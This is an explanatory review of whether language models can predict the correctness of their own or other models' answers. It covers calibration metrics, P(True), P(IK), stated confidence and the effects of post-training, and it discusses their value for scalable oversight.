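# Can language models predict whether their own answers, or those of larger models, are correct, and what does this offer for scalable oversight?

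## What correctness prediction is and how it is scored

Correctness prediction means estimating the probability that a language model's answer to a question is right. The model that gives the answer is the target model, and the system that estimates the probability is the correctness predictor. The predictor may be the target model itself, another model, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Statisticians have studied the quality of such estimates for decades. The newer interest comes partly from the hope that these estimates could help people supervise AI systems.

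A capable language model produces more answers than anyone can check, and some are too hard for its human supervisor to judge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems which "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses an older definition, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, that emphasizes time. It describes the problem as how to make effective use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones.

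Judging how far to trust an answer is a separate problem from getting it right, as an experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows. Four people answered multiple-choice exam questions, first with the help of a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and then, on other questions, without it. Alone they got 57% right. The assistant alone got at most 66%, and people and assistant together got 75%. With the assistant's help, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, a larger increase than in accuracy. On the 84 questions where the group's pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

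A cheap and trustworthy probability of correctness would ease both shortages. Suppose a model has written 10,000 answers, 2,000 of them wrong, and its supervisor has time to check 1,000. Checking at random would find about 200 errors. If the answers were perfectly ranked from least to most likely to be right, all 1,000 checks would find errors. The supervisor could also accept the answers most likely to be right without reading them and send the doubtful ones to an expert. The predictor needs to be cheap because it has to run on every answer, and a small model costs far less than a person. It also needs to be trustworthy, because a predictor that fails on the same questions as the target model would steer the supervisor away from the errors that need finding.

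### Where the probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer to a question $x$ comes from multiplying the probabilities of its tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$, each one given the question and the tokens before it:

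$$P(a_1 \mid x) \times P(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

This number is not the probability that the answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the example of naming the first president of the United States, where "Washington" and a longer phrase naming George Washington are both right and split the probability between them. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each option has a single letter, so its probability is not divided among different wordings. For other questions, researchers can show the model a proposed answer and read off the probability it gives to "true", known as P(True). They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or draw several answers and measure how well they agree. Users normally see only the model's text, not its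 token probabilities. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because one model can have reliable token probabilities and unreliable stated confidence, or the reverse.

The software draws tokens at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary; at temperature 1 they follow the model's probabilities. If 20 of 30 sampled answers are right, the model's chance of answering that question correctly is about two thirds.

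Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, further training that makes the model follow requests and hold a conversation, often with rewards based on human preferences. Instruction tuning changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as well as how it writes, so a result for base models may not hold for the chat models made from them.

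### Two questions that divide the subject

Does the predictor see only the question, or the answer too? Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two cases as different conditional probabilities. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $z$ be the reasoning that the model writes before its answer $\hat{y}$. Then

$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

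If the target model gets a question right on half its attempts, the best forecast from the question alone is 50% for every attempt, right or wrong. A predictor that also reads the answer might give 90% to one attempt and 10% to another. However, the forecast from the question is available before the target model has done any work, so a user can send the question elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues therefore train the early forecast to predict the share of sampled attempts that are correct, and the later one to predict whether the particular answer is correct.

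The target, meaning the model whose correctness is being predicted, can be the predictor itself or another model. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model trained to forecast its own success might learn only how hard questions are in general, which an outside model could also learn. If instead the target has privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about its own correctness that it can use and an outsider cannot, then the best predictor would be the system under supervision, which would complicate oversight.

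| | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting itself | P(IK), "probability that I know": the model's estimate that it will answer correctly | P(True) or stated confidence about its own answer |
| Predicting another model | A forecast of the other model's success | A judge or verifier that grades the other model's answer |

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained models called verifiers to judge whether a worked solution was correct. They generated many candidate solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest, which significantly improved performance.

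### Calibration and ranking

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of the answers it puts at 70%, 70% turn out right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between average prediction and observed accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

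$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better. The third common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), ignores the size of the probabilities and looks only at their order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Writing $p^+$ for the score of the right answer and $p^-$ for that of the wrong one,

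$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-)$$

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

A model that is right 80% of the time might assign every answer an 80% probability of being correct. All its predictions then fall in one bin, where average prediction and accuracy are both 0.8, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is $0.8 \times (0.8-1)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.8-0)^2 = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16$. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so its probabilities don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones even though it is perfectly calibrated.

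The table compares that model with two other predictors for the same 100 answers, 80 of them right. Both of the others sort the answers into a strong group of 80, of which 76 are right, and a weak group of 20, of which 4 are right. They differ only in the confidence scores they give those answers.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
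| 95% for the strong group, 20% for the weak group | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| 99% for the strong group, 85% for the weak group | 0.162 | 0.156 | 0.875 |

ECE does not distinguish the useless predictor in the top row from the good one below it, and AUROC does not distinguish the good one from the overconfident one in the bottom row. The Brier score is affected by both poor sorting and inaccurate probabilities but does not show which is present, so the top and bottom rows have almost the same score for different reasons. In the bottom row, 0.070 of the score comes from wrong answers that the predictor's sorting leaves mixed with right ones, and 0.086 comes from its inaccurate probabilities.

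Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a system is deployed. Which measure is more useful depends on what the supervisor has to decide. A supervisor with time for 20 checks would find 16 of the 20 errors by checking the weak group under either of the sorted predictors, compared with about 4 by checking at random. The exact percentages make no difference to this result. But a supervisor who wants to accept every answer rated above 80% without reading it needs the percentages to be accurate, and would accept every error by relying on the overconfident predictor.

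Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix, provided that some answers with known outcomes are available. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature change, to 2.5, largely fixed this on three different tests. This kind of rescaling cannot separate answers that all have the same score. Supervisors also lack known outcomes on the tasks where oversight is hardest.

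Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the bins. Suppose half the predictions in a bin are 72% and always right, while the other half are 78% and right half the time. The average prediction and the accuracy are both 75%, so the measured gap is zero even though both halves are miscalibrated. Papers also choose their bins differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and count only the model's top answer, which they note makes the error larger. Bowman and colleagues average over five bins. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width and counts the probabilities of all four options. ECE values can therefore be compared safely within a paper, but comparisons between papers are doubtful.

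Comparisons within a single paper show a clear effect of instruction tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with downloadable weights on multiple-choice exam questions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131 on average. The smallest Gemma 3 model in the study, with 4 billion parameters, went from 49% to 58% accuracy in its normal chat format, while its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. On a harder version of the test, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that the ECE of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 0.02 to 0.53 while its accuracy fell from 42% to 40%.

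Base models, too, are calibrated only under some conditions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) covers models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measures calibration by the meanings of their sampled answers. It finds that nearly all the base models are well calibrated when they answer directly. On maths problems, this calibration breaks down when they reason step by step before answering.

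Outsiders can say little about how well calibrated the newest commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Why the share of right calls misleads

Accuracy, the share of a predictor's right-or-wrong verdicts that are correct, can mislead when the target model is rarely wrong. If the target is right 95% of the time, a predictor that calls every answer right scores 95% but finds no errors. A predictor that catches 4 of the 5 errors in every 100 answers but wrongly rejects 8 of the 95 correct answers scores only 91%, although most supervisors would much rather have it. Scoring correct and wrong answers separately shows the difference. The first predictor accepts 100% of correct answers and detects 0% of wrong ones, while the second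 accepts about 92% and detects 80%.

The Brier score has a milder form of the same problem. A predictor that always gives the target's overall accuracy $b$ scores $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for a target that is right half the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. A Brier score of 0.05 is therefore excellent for the weaker target but worse than that constant prediction for the stronger one. Very low accuracy also makes low scores easy to get. Kadavath and colleagues saw this on a code-writing test, where their small models failed almost every problem and so easily got low Brier scores.

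AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its chance level is 0.5 regardless of the proportion of each. But if the sample has only five wrong answers, the estimate depends on those five.

### The tests

Research on correctness prediction often uses three tests with answer keys. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary school to professional exam level. TriviaQA has trivia questions with short answers, and researchers mark a model's answer by matching its text against the accepted one. GSM8K, built by Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems.

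MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K are old by the field's standards, and current frontier models do far better on them than most of the models in correctness-prediction studies. The assistant that Bowman and colleagues used scored between 57% and 66% on MMLU, depending on how it was prompted. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. Among open-weight models, the largest base model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) scores 90.1% on MMLU, 85.6% on TriviaQA and 92.6% on GSM8K before any instruction tuning. Developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 come without one.

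When a model scores high on a benchmark, there are few errors to predict, and some of those come from the benchmark itself. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reported that frontier models score about 95% on GSM8K and that roughly 5% of its questions are faulty. One question mentions ten cattle stalls at first and twenty later. On most of the fifteen benchmarks they re-examined, more than half of the apparent model failures came from faulty questions or wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong and the model is right, every measure described here penalizes a predictor for giving the model's answer a high probability of being correct.

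## Asking a model whether its own answer is right

The easiest correctness predictor to set up is the target model itself, since this requires no second system and often no extra training. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed P(True) for this purpose in 2022, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

### P(True) step by step

Their first idea failed. They replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", to see whether a model could reject every concrete option instead of only weighing the options against each other. Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely even after seeing examples. They then asked about one answer at a time:

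1. Give the model a question and sample an answer at temperature 1.
2. Put the question and the sampled answer into a new prompt that ends with a choice between True and False.
3. Read off the probability that the model gives to the letter for True as its next output.

The second prompt looks like this, with a different question from theirs:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed answer: Sydney
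Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

If the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.3 at this point, P(True) is 0.3, and the model doesn't need to write anything. Each verdict has its own letter, so different wordings of the same verdict don't split its probability. The proposed answer can be long. On maths problems the model judges a whole written solution, and on coding problems a whole program.

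Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Besides TriviaQA and GSM8K, they used Lambada (supplying the missing last word of a passage), HumanEval (writing short Python functions, which software tests) and arithmetic problems such as multiplying two three-digit numbers.

The researchers first tried the True/False format on human-written answers from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes, but its own answers were harder to judge. A model's own wrong answer is one to which it gave enough probability to write, so the answer may lie close to the line between what the model would label true and what it would label false. Consistent with this, answers from smaller models were easier to judge for models of every size.

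P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained only six handwritten examples that were the same for every test. It tended to be near 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer scored above 50%, right or wrong. The largest model's scores still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers put 20 examples from the same test into the prompt, each with the correct verdict, calibration became reasonably good. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mainly helped the model set its probabilities rather than tell right answers from wrong ones. Twenty marked answers are easy to get for trivia questions, but a supervisor might not be able to supply them for a task that no one can mark reliably.

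Showing the model more of its own attempts also helped. The model samples five answers, sees them listed as "brainstormed ideas", and then judges one of them. If the samples for the question above were Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Canberra, the prompt would list them before asking whether Sydney is correct. Performance rose significantly on the short-answer tests but less on GSM8K and HumanEval. Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models often wrote varied correct solutions to the same coding problem, so differences between samples are weak evidence about whether any of them works. This is one likely reason for the smaller gains.

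### Is checking easier than answering?

In the same experiments, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than sampled answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues read this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation, which fits the intuition that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. If this held in general, it would help oversight, because each new model would be better than the last at catching its own errors.

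However, the gap can grow even if the judge doesn't improve. For example, a judge might accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model answers 5% of questions correctly, 17% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 12 percentage points. If it answers 40% correctly, 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 33 points. The smallest models got almost nothing right on some of these tests, so this probably explains part of the trend. AUROC avoids this problem, and it also rose with model size, even when models judged their own answers, which become harder to judge as they improve.

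Two years later, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, came to a much less hopeful conclusion. To measure generation, they had a model write several answers to a question and scored one picked at random. They then showed the model all of its answers and scored the one it chose as best, which measures discrimination. Both scores come from the same pool of answers, so the difference between them measures how much the model's choice improves on a random pick.

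Across 14 models and four tests, letting a model choose among its own candidate answers usually raised accuracy only slightly or lowered it. Llama 2 70B Chat fell from 42.5% to 36.6% on GSM8K, while GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models in the study, rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. Only two gains were statistically significant, both on TriviaQA, and the larger was about three points. Stronger models tended to benefit more from choosing. Longer prompts with more examples didn't reliably help, and scoring each candidate separately, which is closer to P(True), gave much the same result as choosing among them. The models chose far better on TriviaQA when the wrong candidates were replaced with correct answers to other questions, so the difficulty came from how plausible their real mistakes were.

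These two results are compatible, because Jiang and colleagues tested choices between answers to the same question, while the P(True) result also depends on comparing answers to different questions. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong, and gives its answers a P(True) of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Its accuracy is 50% overall and 100% where P(True) exceeds 0.5. Choosing among several samples for the same question would not improve accuracy, because the samples are either all right or all wrong. A supervisor deciding which answers to check needs to compare answers across questions, and the P(True) result is evidence that a model's scores can help with this, though the model may be doing little more than recognising hard questions.

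Neither study included models that reason at length before answering, so their numbers are out of date. Their distinction between a score that sorts questions and a score that sorts attempts at the same question is still useful.

### Confidence in words

P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold. Stated confidence, such as "85%" or "very likely", requires only the model's text, but nothing in how models generate text guarantees that it is related in any way to their token probabilities or accuracy.

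Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that a model's stated confidence is often better calibrated than the probability it gives its answer. They tested five chat models, including ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4, on about 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, the science test SciQ, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They compared stated confidence with the probability of the model's most common answer. Because they lacked token probabilities, they estimated that probability from ten samples, so an answer that appeared seven times counted as 70%. They also estimated P(True) by sampling. The table gives the ECE of each method.

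| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, share of ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| ChatGPT, stated confidence | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated confidence with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated confidence | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
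| GPT-4, stated confidence with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

For the rows with four guesses, Tian and colleagues prompted the model for four possible answers, each with a probability, and kept the most probable one. They took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The method had its largest effect on SciQ, where it cut ChatGPT's error by almost three quarters. Reasoning step by step before giving a confidence did not help these models.

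Stated confidence improved how closely the confidence values matched actual accuracy more than it improved how well they ranked the answers. The ranking was tested by measuring how accuracy rises as a system drops its least confident answers. On TriviaQA and SciQ, the two GPT models ranked their answers about equally well with either method, and stated confidence was clearly better only on TruthfulQA. The result also varied between developers. Claude 2 behaved much like ChatGPT, Claude 1 stated its confidence poorly, and the gains for Llama 2 70B Chat were inconsistent.

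Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's stated confidence is related to its behavior. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and large DeepSeek and Qwen models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. In a separate prompt, each model saw its answer again and rated its confidence on a ten-class scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The researchers then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but it helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities.

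They also added a pattern to Gemma's internal activations, which they had extracted by comparing high-confidence with low-confidence cases. Gemma abstained less often when they pushed it towards high confidence and more often when they pushed it towards low confidence. Decoding the activations just before the answer gave them more information about confidence than either the token probabilities or the stated level did. A supervisor who sees only the model's text therefore probably has less information about its confidence than a probe could read.

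### What post-training does

Explanations of why instruction tuning harms calibration focus on what the training rewards. Kadavath and colleagues note that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward, so moderate probabilities tend to become extreme. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research which found that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing.

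Tuning also introduces a conversation format, with markers that show which text came from the user and which from the model. The text given to the base models in the 2022 experiments did not explicitly mark which words were the model's own. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They used the six open-weight models from their comparison of base and tuned versions: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion).

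For each MMLU question, they proposed each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was in that answer. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The proposed answer appeared either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message along with the question. The table shows the ECE for two of the models.

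| Model and condition | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned, no chat format | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned, answer as the model's own | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned, answer as the user's | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B, tuned, no chat format | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
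| Gemma 3 27B, tuned, answer as the model's own | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B, tuned, answer as the user's | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Averaged over the six models, confidence in an answer was 15.8 percentage points higher with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases when the same answer appeared as the model's own instead of the user's. Confidence rose for right and wrong answers alike. The increase was most visible among wrong answers in which a model had almost no confidence when they came from the user. Its confidence in some of these rose as high as 60% when they appeared as its own. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 135% to 243% for answers attributed to the user and 198% to 315% for answers attributed to the model.

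Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". It runs against sycophancy, another known tendency of chat models, which would lead a model to agree more with an answer from the user. The researchers propose that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since otherwise it would have said something else. But on MMLU they put every option in the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have chosen, so the effect comes from how the prompt presents the answer and does not require the model to have produced it. The percentage and phrase prompts also asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the difference.

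The remedy is therefore to present the model's answer as if the user had supplied it, then ask for a confidence score. This needs no training and works through an ordinary chat interface. On average, it lowered ECE from 0.29 to 0.19 with P(True), from 0.61 to 0.43 with percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 with phrases. The base models averaged 0.10, 0.39 and 0.34 respectively, so the remedy brought ECE below the base models' level for phrases but closed only about half the gap for P(True).

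It is less certain how much this helps a supervisor. Because the models judged all four options, three quarters of the answers in the MMLU test were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence overall will reduce ECE. A supervisor mainly wants a score for the answer the model chose, which in these tuned models was right between 58% and 83% of the time, so there is less overconfidence to remove. The paper reports calibration and Brier scores but not AUROC, so it is possible that the swap mostly shifts the confidence scores, as a temperature change does, without making errors easier to find.

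Further tests address part of this objection. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, the models judged a single answer per question, and presenting it as their own still raised confidence by 7.5 to 19.6 points on average, depending on the test and method. The effect on calibration was very uneven, though. On GSM8K, the ECE of Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B changed by 0.02 or less with every method. GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, showed the bias on MMLU, where its confidence rose by about 8 points with P(True), 11 with percentages and 22 with phrases.

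In the six tuned models, stated percentages were on average twice as badly calibrated as P(True), whereas Tian and colleagues (2023) saw the opposite in ChatGPT. Much of the difference may come from the method, since the earlier study asked only about answers that the models had chosen. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of score for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models and found them close, with stated confidence often slightly better. It also found that token probabilities can mislead when a model reasons first. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, it gives the letter C nearly all the probability, however doubtful the reasoning was.

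The type of post-training also affects how useful a model's confidence is. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares three methods on maths problems: supervised fine-tuning on example solutions, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on its own attempts. Distillation gave the most useful confidence before any reasoning, fine-tuning gave the best signal for when to stop reasoning, and reinforcement learning gave the most reliable score for combining finished answers. In the distilled models, confidence late in the reasoning could even be higher for worse answers. A confidence score that works at one stage of one model's reasoning may therefore fail at another stage or in another model.

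Developers can also train for calibration directly, by rewarding a model for confidence that matches its results. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even after such training, stated confidence tends to cluster on a few values. The paper's remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. With one training method, this raised the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across maths tasks from 0.62 to 0.98, so the model's confidence followed the difficulty of the tasks much more closely.

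### Calibration of frontier models in 2026

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that developers generally don't report their models' calibration, though OpenAI did in its technical report on GPT-4. For newer commercial models, the evidence comes from outside researchers, who mostly have to rely on the models' stated confidence.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study (one whose analysis plan is published in advance). On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

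To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, when the true probability was 10%. For the 20-year margin, it was 81%, when the true probability was 92%. Like people, the models were overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy. This is a problem for oversight because confidence scores are most inflated on the tasks where a supervisor most needs a warning.

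Models trained to reason before answering did much better on this test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other chat models, and their ECE was 0.04, compared with 0.15. They also gave more precise numbers, choosing a multiple of 5% in 61% of cases, while the other models did so in 91%. The researchers acknowledge that part of the reasoning models' advantage could come from having seen the life tables in training.

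ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest.

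Those scores partly reflect accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so giving 82.7% as its confidence every time would have scored 0.143. Its actual score is clearly but moderately better. Some of that improvement must come from recognising the unanswerable questions, which is easier than spotting a mistake in a calculation. Within each model family, larger models scored better. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, with scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

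Frontier models now often work as agents that search through files and use tools, and there is less evidence on how well they judge their own answers in this setting. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When only the relevant documents were present, GPT-5.6 gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 98.5%, but 83% were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. It gave 97 answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 94.5%, and 95% of those were right. When the relevant documents were mixed with many irrelevant ones, the answers to which Claude Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence had an average confidence of 93.5%, and 89% were right.

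However, the grading software rejected some correct answers because of how the model wrote a date, a sum of money or a company's name, which makes any model look more overconfident than it is. Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the harder condition came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. After a provisional correction of the marking, the share fell to about half. Marking errors can't as easily explain the difference between the two models, since the same software graded both, but 41 questions from a single author are a narrow basis for comparing them.

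Newer models may be more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines GPT, Claude and Gemini models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. With the researchers' own prompts, verdicts in the newer generation agreed more closely with the models' stated confidence. These prompts also improved calibration in both generations. When a judge is consistent, a supervisor doesn't have to deal with a score that contradicts the verdict, though both can still be wrong.

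A model's estimate of whether it can solve a research problem can be somewhat informative even before it attempts the problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling open conjectures in geometry. On the 87 conjectures it then attempted, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714.

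## Predicting success before an answer is written

In the 2022 study that introduced P(True), Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that their own answer would be correct, which they called P(IK).

### How P(IK) training works

The researchers first considered having the model write its confidence as text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would then adapt the forecast to new kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gains. Instead, they added an extra output to the network, called a value head. After the model has read the question, this head returns a single number, the probability that the model will answer correctly. The training has four steps:

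1. Sample 30 answers to a TriviaQA question at temperature 1.
2. Mark each answer as right or wrong using the answer key.
3. Put 30 copies of the question into the training set, labelled "I know" for each right answer and "I don't know" for each wrong one.
4. Train the whole network, including the new head, to predict these labels.

The training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If a share $s$ of the 30 answers is right and the head gives the probability $p$, the average loss over the 30 copies is

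$$L(p) = -\bigl[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

This is lowest when $p = s$, so the model learns a probability even though each label is only a yes or no.

The share of a model's answers that are right does not always measure what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example in which a model has to name a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

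The 52-billion-parameter model's forecasts were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested the same model on other tasks to see how far the skill transferred. They also trained a version on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and writing Python functions. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

| Test | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
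|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Scores on Lambada improved the most, but only because the second version had trained on it. GSM8K was not among the four training tasks, so the rise in its score from 0.624 to 0.752 is better evidence that varied training helps with an unfamiliar task. Larger models also transferred better from trivia to the other tasks.

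Calibration transferred less well than ranking. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low forecasts to nearly all Lambada questions, and its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. On GSM8K it was mostly underconfident after trivia training and overconfident after training on four tasks. A supervisor who uses a predictor on a new task therefore can't assume that answers with an 80% forecast will be correct as often as they were on earlier tasks.

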